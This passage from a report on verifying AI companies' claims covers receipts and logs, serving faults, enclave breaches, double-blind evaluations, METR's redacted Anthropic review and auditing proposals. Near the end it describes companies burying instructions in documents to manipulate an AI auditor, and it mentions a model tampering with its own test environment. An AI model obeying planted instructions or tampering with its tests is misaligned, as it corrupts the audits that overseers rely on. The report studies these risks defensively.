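Receipts can all be valid even when some are missing. If the log's operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten will pass every check. To catch this, the owner could download the whole log or require services to publish in several logs. Neither helps if the agent used a service that issues no receipts, and Figuera writes that no service issued them in 2026. For payments, the owner can read the bank statement, which is already an outside record, but most of the tools an agent uses provide nothing similar.

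| Evidence | Reveals altered entries | Reveals missing entries | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts signed by the framework | Only if someone else altered them | No | The framework |
| Append-only log written by the framework | Yes, if an outsider holds an earlier root or checkpoint | Only entries removed after that checkpoint | The framework, at the time of writing |
| Receipts signed by the tool provider | Yes | Only if the owner can obtain every receipt | The tool provider |
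| Gateway that records before it acts | Yes, if an outsider holds a checkpoint | Yes, for actions that must pass through it | Whoever runs the gateway |

Two early proposals to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, would make records from different parties easier to compare. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a common format for an agent's conversations. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records linked by a shared identifier. Each service would record the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

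### Whether a tool result is true

A receipt signed by a bank is strong evidence of a payment because the bank controls the account and can be held accountable for its statement. A search engine's signature on a list of results would be much weaker evidence because the search engine did not write the pages and may not know whether they are accurate.

To check whether a result is true, an auditor therefore needs a source that did not get its information from the tool. If a fraudster had replaced the invoice before the agent opened it, the framework, the model provider and the bank could all produce accurate, matching records of an $800 payment to the wrong account. The supplier would probably be the first to notice, because the payment would not have arrived.

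## Observations of commercial AI services

Evidence about everyday AI services comes from customers, independent researchers and companies' explanations of what went wrong. Outsiders have noticed serious faults before the companies did, but often could not identify the cause. Some of the evidence concerns services that already run in secure enclaves, two of which attackers breached in November 2026.

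### A label that keeps changing

OpenAI attaches a label called system_fingerprint to answers from one of its older programming interfaces. The company says that the label identifies the set-up that handled the request, and that developers should treat a new value as a sign that something has changed.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 69,600 of these labels for six model names. They sent the same prompt every time, in batches of 100, from one American account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. They varied only the time, so any change in the label had to come from OpenAI.

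| Model name | Share of answers with the most common label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable of the four dated model names had 37 labels, although researchers and auditors widely assume that a dated name refers to a frozen version. Two gpt-4.1 answers picked at random from the two months have at most a 7.2 per cent chance of sharing a label, since that is the share of the most common label. An auditor who noted the label during a test and compared it with the label on a later answer would therefore nearly always find a mismatch, even if nothing important had changed.

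The labels don't show that OpenAI changed any weights, because OpenAI has not published exactly what determines them, and a software update or a different type of chip might be enough to change them. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 labels with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version OpenAI says it pointed to at the time, and gpt-4.1 shared 156 with its dated version. No other pair of names shared any. The label therefore probably depends partly on the model and partly on something that varies between servers or over time.

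The study shows that OpenAI serves each named model from many set-ups that it labels differently, and that customers cannot tell which differences matter. The counts do not show how much the answers varied, or whether customers in other countries saw the same labels. But they are enough to rule out using system_fingerprint to confirm that a model name still refers to the same system. Providers also write these labels themselves, so a dishonest one could swap the model without changing the label. OpenAI now describes the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

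### Faults that customers noticed first

OpenAI's own checks did not stop an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

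In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's serving software prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Some people who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some got computer code with obvious errors. The bug did not change the model's weights, so a hash of them would have matched throughout.

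Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's responses worse. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The service tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so some customers had repeated problems while others had none. An auditor with a single account could easily have seen no problem. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

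Some customers suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models to save money. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its technical explanation is detailed and plausible, but customers could not have confirmed it from the models' answers, because a secret switch to a cheaper set-up might have caused similar complaints.

A customer also discovered that entries were missing from the audit logs OpenAI provides to business customers. In November 2025 OpenAI had split a large internal program into smaller ones and misconfigured one of them, which then stopped publishing some entries. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the problem from the customer and opened an incident on 19 February 2026, about three months after the split. Checking the entries one by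 one would not have revealed the gap, because every entry that did appear could have been accurate.

Problems are easier to detect when several companies host the same open-weight model, because their services can be compared with the developer's own. Moonshot AI made this comparison for Kimi K2, and some hosts' services were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to its own. Karvonen and colleagues call the underlying statistics coarse. The statistics describe how the model called tools, so the score does not mean that 28 to 39 per cent of the answers were wrong. A host could score badly because it had quantized the weights or because its software handled tool calls incorrectly. Either would matter to a company that wanted to run an agent on the service.

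In late December 2025, reports said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a remedy. Regulators could see that harm had occurred without knowing the version, but to find out whether the remedy worked, they would want to give both versions the same requests, and they would need xAI to supply the old one.

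### Testing one version and releasing another

A company can also submit one version of a model for testing and release a different one. The best-known examples involve Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. AI companies often quote the resulting rankings in their announcements.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that LMArena had let a few large companies privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The exact number could be slightly wrong because the researchers relied partly on asking the unnamed models who had made them, which is weak evidence for any single model. LMArena replied that it is not unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more versions.

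Reporting only the best of many scores is misleading even if every score is honest. Suppose the lab with the cyberattack test has 27 versions of its model, and each has a 20 per cent chance of solving any given task. That is the level at which the lab must use stronger safeguards. On a test of 100 tasks, each version has about a 2.5 per cent chance of solving 12 or fewer through luck alone. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

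1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁷ ≈ 50%

The lab could then release that version and truthfully announce its score of 12 per cent. An auditor who retested it with new tasks would probably get a score close to 20 per cent. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so its best score would have reflected some real improvement as well as luck. Without the other 26 scores, an outsider has no good way to tell how much of the best score was due to each.

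In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, placing second. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation. It released a different version. When LMArena added the released model to its ranking, the model ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons so that people could read the experimental version's answers.

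The test was accurate, and Meta had disclosed, though not prominently, that the version of Llama 4 tested on LMArena was a special one. Outsiders could quickly expose the difference between the tested and released versions because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run it and compare its style with the answers on LMArena. If Meta had offered Llama 4 only through its own service, outsiders would have had to trust Meta to give them the version it had released.

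### Secrets planted in prompts

Providers also make promises about how they handle customers' prompts, and outsiders can test some of these promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake login keys for an empty cloud account. If anyone opened the link or tried the keys, Dragos knew which prompt they came from and which service had received it.

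Planting a key in a prompt is a much simpler test than statistically comparing models, and it needs no reference copy. A single use of the key is strong evidence that someone read the prompt. An unused key is much weaker evidence of privacy, because someone could read the prompt and ignore the key.

The study ran from July to November 2026 and found breaches at three providers, none of which had noticed them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of the stolen requests used a setting called zero data retention, under which a provider should not routinely store a prompt after answering it.

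On 22 November OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, announced that it had removed three providers and notified customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of a particular model. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing, and an endpoint must pass a check to regain the label. The check gives customers better evidence than the provider's own promise, though they now have to trust OpenRouter's testing.

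Dragos also found that some services ignored customers' privacy settings. One Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that resell the lab's models. In another case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted the link planted in it in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so it concluded that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the prompt.

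Dragos did not name the lab. After OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax disabled this on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored links and said it had found no other sign of prompts reaching third parties. Automated security checks could well explain many of the opened links. A planted link can show that a system processed a prompt in a way the customer had refused, but it usually can't show why.

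The study also found that companies unknown to customers were handling their requests. One routing service was forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace of cheap resellers, and later told Dragos that it had stopped. Some sellers on that marketplace had recorded prompts and tried to use the keys they contained. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to the start of every prompt, so a safety evaluation of the model alone would not cover its behavior with those tokens added.

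The known cases set a minimum for the number of such problems, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how common the problems are. Dragos tested widely used services, not a random sample of the industry, and its method could not detect an undisclosed change of model. Users noticed the faults in GPT-4o and Claude because the answers were strange. A change from 16-bit to 8-bit weights would usually produce ordinary answers, and even the best statistical tests often miss it.

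### What private inference services publish

Some companies now use private inference, in which they run models in secure enclaves so that even their own staff should be unable to read customers' prompts. Auditors can use the same attestation reports as customers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple lists the measurement of every software version it uses in a public append-only log, and the phone sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry. Apple also publishes the software, the source code of some security components, and a tool that lets researchers run the system on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Outsiders can therefore check much of the software. But Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers, so a regulator that distrusted Apple would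 have little independent evidence about the hardware.

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses chips from AMD and NVIDIA, and WhatsApp has published a technical description of the system. An outside company keeps the log of approved software versions, which makes it harder for WhatsApp or its owner, Meta, to give one customer different software without leaving a record.

Meta paid Trail of Bits to review the design, and Trail of Bits found gaps in what the enclave measured. A customer's phone would not have detected these gaps, because it checks only whether a measurement is on the approved list.

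Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing private inference. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a technical paper on the subject earlier. How much outsiders can verify will depend on what OpenAI publishes about the software and who decides which measurements are acceptable.

### Two breaches of enclave services

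Smaller providers already sell private inference. One of them, Phala, runs models only in enclaves and uses attestation as evidence that it keeps its promise not to retain prompts. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, but Miller, citing a post on X, lists Phala as apparently one of them. Providers that use enclaves handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in total, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the three.

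Miller reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. The attacker also had to break into another Phala system that the enclave was not meant to protect. In Miller's view, the enclave should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An independent developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported similar bypasses in software that handled Phala's customer traffic.

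Because of the breach, Phala lost its traffic from OpenRouter, which had provided most of its business. OpenRouter sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November and has sent none since.

Attestation can protect customers from this kind of mistake only if their software sends nothing until it has verified a report from the server that will process the prompt. A customer who uses a reseller may have to rely on the reseller for this check. If the reseller doesn't do it, the customer could be paying for an enclave but getting no more protection than an ordinary server provides.

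Phala had a separate incident a few months earlier. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that on 1 June an attacker used a flaw in the company's cloud service to change other people's protected virtual machines. Phala fixed the flaw, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers.

At NEAR AI, another private inference company, an attacker gained control of one server by exploiting a flaw in software running inside the enclave. The software was SGLang, the open-source program the company used to serve models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

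The attacker also took account details for about 100 users and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system that did not use enclaves. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored private conversations or uploaded files. It fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and notified the users whose data it knew the attacker had accessed.

Customers who checked the attestation report would have seen no mismatch, because the SGLang flaw was part of the approved software. The measurement would have been correct before the attack and probably during it, since it records only what a machine loads at the start. Someone who can run programs inside an enclave might also be able to change the answers. NEAR AI did not report any such changes, but a flaw of this kind could undermine claims about which model produced an answer as well as promises of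 privacy.

NEAR AI publishes its code and settings, so outsiders can review them. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of the software since July. In August its reviewers recorded a missing safeguard that the attacker later exploited, but they missed the two other weaknesses that made the attack possible. The safeguard was still missing in November. The reviewers would not have had this chance with a closed service, but publishing the code did not ensure that anyone would fix what they found.

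Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, which the firm zkSecurity carried out in 2025 on a component that both Phala and NEAR AI use. None of the private inference providers Miller knows of offers rewards for finding flaws in these systems. Volunteers do most of the checking. They compare the published code with the attestation reports and look for anything the operator could change without altering the measurement.

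Volunteers can miss serious problems too. In November 2026 a researcher known as KTibow reported a weakness in Venice, which resells private inference with what it calls end-to-end encryption. A Venice employee, or anyone who broke into the company's servers, could have read answers that only the customer should have been able to read. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing the weakness, and Miller did one of those reviews.

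## Case reports of outside evaluations and audits of closed models

Volunteers can review a service such as NEAR AI's because its code is public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and most of the software secret, so outsiders can examine them only on terms the developer accepts. Several groups have negotiated such terms since 2024. Some sealed the model and the test questions inside an enclave, and others sent people into the company to read its records, but all of them still had to take something important on trust.

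### A trial run with GPT-2

An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's service reveals the test questions to the developer, which could then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Developers rarely give evaluators a copy of the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements protected evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

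In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested a secure enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic sent a model and the institute sent a dataset to an enclave that neither could read. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so no real secrets were at risk.

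The job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The enclave's speed had little effect on the total time, but the test had only five questions, and a real evaluation has far more.

Both parties relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the attestation reports. Someone else could have checked them, but the parties would then have had to trust that checker instead. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer of a closed model would want to hide. The trial showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and carry it out, but not whether either would entrust anything valuable to an enclave.

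### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, while Google had not seen their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical account, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

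Six organisations took part. Google DeepMind supplied the model, and Google's cloud business supplied the machine. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that manages the two sides' files and approvals. MLCommons, an industry consortium, supplied prompts from its AILuminate safety test. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit where Brundage works, ran that test. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test, using its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

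The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the code for the test.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its files for the other to practise on.
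5. Each uploads its real files and code, with the secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed on.

In the sixth step, a party has to approve code that it cannot fully read. To make this possible, the designers wrote a list of permitted functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The list includes multiplying two matrices, for example, but not opening a network connection. If the enclave confirms that the blacked-out code uses only permitted functions, the evaluator knows the code cannot copy the prompts to the developer, whatever else it does.

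AVERI's test ran on one NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could see neither the two evaluators' prompts nor the model's responses to them.

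| | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's weights | Could see | Could not see |
| Google's code for running Gemini | Could see | Could see only part |
| Prompts and answers | Could not see | Could see |
| Signed hash of the enclave's software | Could see | Could see |

The paper shows that the procedure works with a real product and a real test, but it reports no safety scores. It also describes three gaps. First, nobody could check all of the code against the list of permitted functions, because Gemini uses components that exist only in Google's private software and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Second, Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical file because every build uses a private signing key. Third, Google's own services signed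 and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more together than separately. Trask and colleagues write that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them. That is less reassuring in this test, because Google was not only the cloud provider but also owned the model, wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect and checked the report. Google might not have needed the chip maker's help either, since the attacks of 2025 extracted keys from TDX machines by physical means. Nothing suggests that Google tried any of this. The test gave AVERI good protection against an accidental leak of its prompts into training data, but much less against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them.

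AVERI also had to accept that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use, because none of the seven steps verifies this. A lab that wanted a flattering result could load a more cautious version and pass, even if the test stayed fully confidential. Google had to accept AVERI's grading because it could not read the answers.

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which would fill 25 chips like the one in the test. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next goal. They also speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. That seems optimistic, since the attacker at NEAR AI took control of software inside an enclave, probably without changing the enclave's measurement.

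### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Some claims about a developer, such as how much AI is speeding up its research, cannot be checked by questioning its model. This speedup affects how soon more dangerous models might arrive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the speedup at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews.

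METR saw a great deal that outsiders normally do not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its list, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, internal models' benchmark scores, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore worked largely from figures Anthropic had produced.

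METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

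An outsider can repeat only part of this calculation. Mowshowitz points out that the released models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the internal models' scores rule this out. Only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can check the internal scores.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several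 plausible interpretations.

Readers who rely on the conclusion therefore have to trust that Anthropic's figures were genuine, that it withheld nothing that would have changed the conclusion, and that METR interpreted ambiguous evidence sensibly. They cannot even check the records and interviews for contradictions, as METR could. Mowshowitz wants Congress to request the full report and suggests a subpoena, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic decide who reads it.

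The access did provide information that no test of a public model could have. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

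METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and thought, based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

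METR's finding was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own public statement. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not steer the result, but not strong evidence, because an AI company may not mind appearing to move fast.

In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions. In a separate study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let the companies decide which non-public evidence it could disclose, but gave them no editorial control.

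None of these reviews assumed a hostile company. The first in the series was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much deception it could have withstood. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

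| Level | Access | What the auditors could detect | What they could miss | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, mostly on one system, with limited non-public information | Honest errors in the company's tests and claims | Most fraud, and risks elsewhere in the company | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Months, with interviews and extensive internal documents from across the company | Errors, broken policies and claims that the records contradict | Hidden training runs, and records that the company has prepared for the audit | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
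| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer of the company's statements taken for granted | Some deliberate deception | Deception beyond the reach of the available checks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test every assumption that matters | Any deception large enough to change the conclusion | Small deceptions | Not yet feasible |

AAL-2 and AAL-3 differ in who controls the evidence. An auditor at AAL-2 reads far more than one at AAL-1, but both see only what the company keeps and agrees to show. If the company has written a false record, its other files may only seem to confirm it. Auditors therefore need evidence that the company cannot invent or withhold, such as commitments it made before it knew which records they would open, or an outside count of its computing power. Much of the technology for this is immature, so Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research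 and early trials.

Broader audits would also take much more work. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks and answered one question about one company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. If each took as much work as METR's question, an audit of one company would take about two person-years. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but there may not be enough qualified people to audit every leading company.

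METR's work only partly fits the scheme. It lasted nearly three months and drew on extensive internal data, as an AAL-2 audit would, but covered a single topic. Like audits at the first two levels, it would probably have failed if the company had consistently falsified its data.

The results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor would have to choose the conditions carefully, because a finding that lapsed whenever OpenAI's configuration label changed, for instance, would rarely be valid.

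### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose METR, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted free tokens and used them mostly to analyse data. If METR spent them on Anthropic's own models, as seems likely, it used those models to help process evidence about their developer.

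An auditor that refuses payment removes one obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the company for access, which the company can give to a friendlier auditor next time. An evaluator known for seeing what others cannot may be reluctant to risk losing that access, even if nobody mentions the possibility. METR's critical reviews suggest that it has resisted this pressure so far, but oversight should not have to rely on one organisation's character.

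The double-blind test raises a similar problem. The paper about it has 30 authors, half of whom have a Google affiliation. OpenMined also thanks Google for early funding and support, though its main backer for this work is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The authors are open about these ties and the gaps in the test, but their paper is not an independent assessment of whether the test protected AVERI's prompts from Google.

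Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also want a body to oversee auditors, which could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

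They consider it urgent to find alternatives to having the company pay its own auditor. Every developer could pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to hire and assign auditors. The company would then no longer choose its auditor or pay it directly, and removing the choice is probably the more important change.

Waiting periods could be hard to enforce in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's AI law by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, reports that after finishing their work on it, one contributor joined Anthropic, another joined OpenAI, and a third joined the state agency that receives incident reports under the law. A strict rule might leave regulators and auditors with few experts to hire.

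### Interviews, visits and whistleblowers

Interviews help auditors understand ambiguous records, and staff questioned separately may contradict each other or the documents. But interviews are a poor way to find something that only a few people know. If 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers know about a hidden training run, auditors who interview 15 researchers at random have about a 26 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 20, who would still have to reveal it. The chance could be zero if the company picks the interviewees.

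Auditors who work inside a company have an advantage because they can come across things that nobody selected for them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept its right to demand redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Six people cannot watch everything, and a company that wanted to hide something would know whom to hide it from.

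Auditors don't need to find whistleblowers, who come forward themselves. If each of the 20 researchers has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the hidden run, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If each person's chance is 10 per cent, this rises to 88 per cent. Real colleagues influence each other, so the true figures would probably be lower, but legal protection that makes each person only slightly braver is inexpensive and could be more useful than many extra interviews. A whistleblower's account is only a starting point, because a sincere employee can be wrong and someone with the power to demand records has to follow it up.

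### What laws and pledges require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in assessing each new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on such risks and report a serious danger, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. It does not require developers to hire an auditor. If the lab with the cyberattack test falls under SB 53, it could face a penalty for reporting a score it knew was false, but only if someone discovered that the score was false.

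Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. For now, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, contains stronger written commitments. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Few evaluators are available, so companies could use the second exception often. The code is voluntary, but the AI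 Act, the law behind it, lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code. Because these powers don't depend on the company's choice of auditor, they may be the strongest of the measures described here against a dishonest developer.

In the United States, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026, and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Standards for such work were still at an early stage in January, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information. Companies may therefore hire auditors before the standards for their work are settled.

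The pledge is also voluntary. A company could keep it by hiring a firm for a short review of documents the company had selected, or by giving a team full access to its offices for a year, and both would be called auditors. If companies had to state the assurance level, one that bought the cheaper review would at least have to disclose it.

### An auditor in a box

Redaction leaves the public dependent on the few people who have read the evidence. A proposal known as the "auditor in a box" would have an AI model read it instead. The model would examine the company's confidential records in a sealed environment and answer questions that both sides had approved. It would then be erased along with everything it had read, leaving only the answers. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar technique, in which AI summarises or analyses information too sensitive for the company to share directly.

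In Anthropic's case, such a model could check whether the redacted evidence supports a speed-up of at least 1.5. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so 20 answers would reveal at most 20 bits. That would be little use to a competitor trying to learn how Anthropic trains its models, unless someone chose the questions to extract a particular secret. Rival companies, regulators and critics of METR could each submit questions without seeing the evidence.

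The two sides would first have to agree on a model to act as judge. Many of the strongest models belong to the companies that need auditing. Critics of Anthropic would not accept Claude as its judge, and Anthropic would not give its secrets to a model that only OpenAI could inspect. An open-weight model would be a reasonable compromise, though it might be less capable, and nobody could prove that it had no backdoor.

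The company could also write its documents to influence the AI model reading them. It might bury instructions to the model in a long file, or test misleading records privately on the same model until they passed, much as a business could test its prompts against a public guardrail. One defence is to make the company commit to its records before anyone chooses the model and the questions. The model could still make ordinary mistakes, as AI readers did when they mistook genuine agent logs for altered ones.

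An AI auditor confined to a sealed system also cannot investigate anything outside it. It can read a million pages overnight and notice that two of them contradict each other, but it cannot inspect the company's offices, ask an engineer what a locked room is for, or learn of a training run that the company never recorded.

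## Feasibility studies on detecting undeclared models and computing

If a company never records a training run, an auditor has nothing to read, recompute or attest. The lab with the cyberattack test could have proved everything in its announcement while running a far more dangerous model on other chips.

Researchers have begun to study how a verifier could find an undeclared model. Most of this is design work. Experiments have mostly used a few chips in a laboratory, and there have been few field trials.

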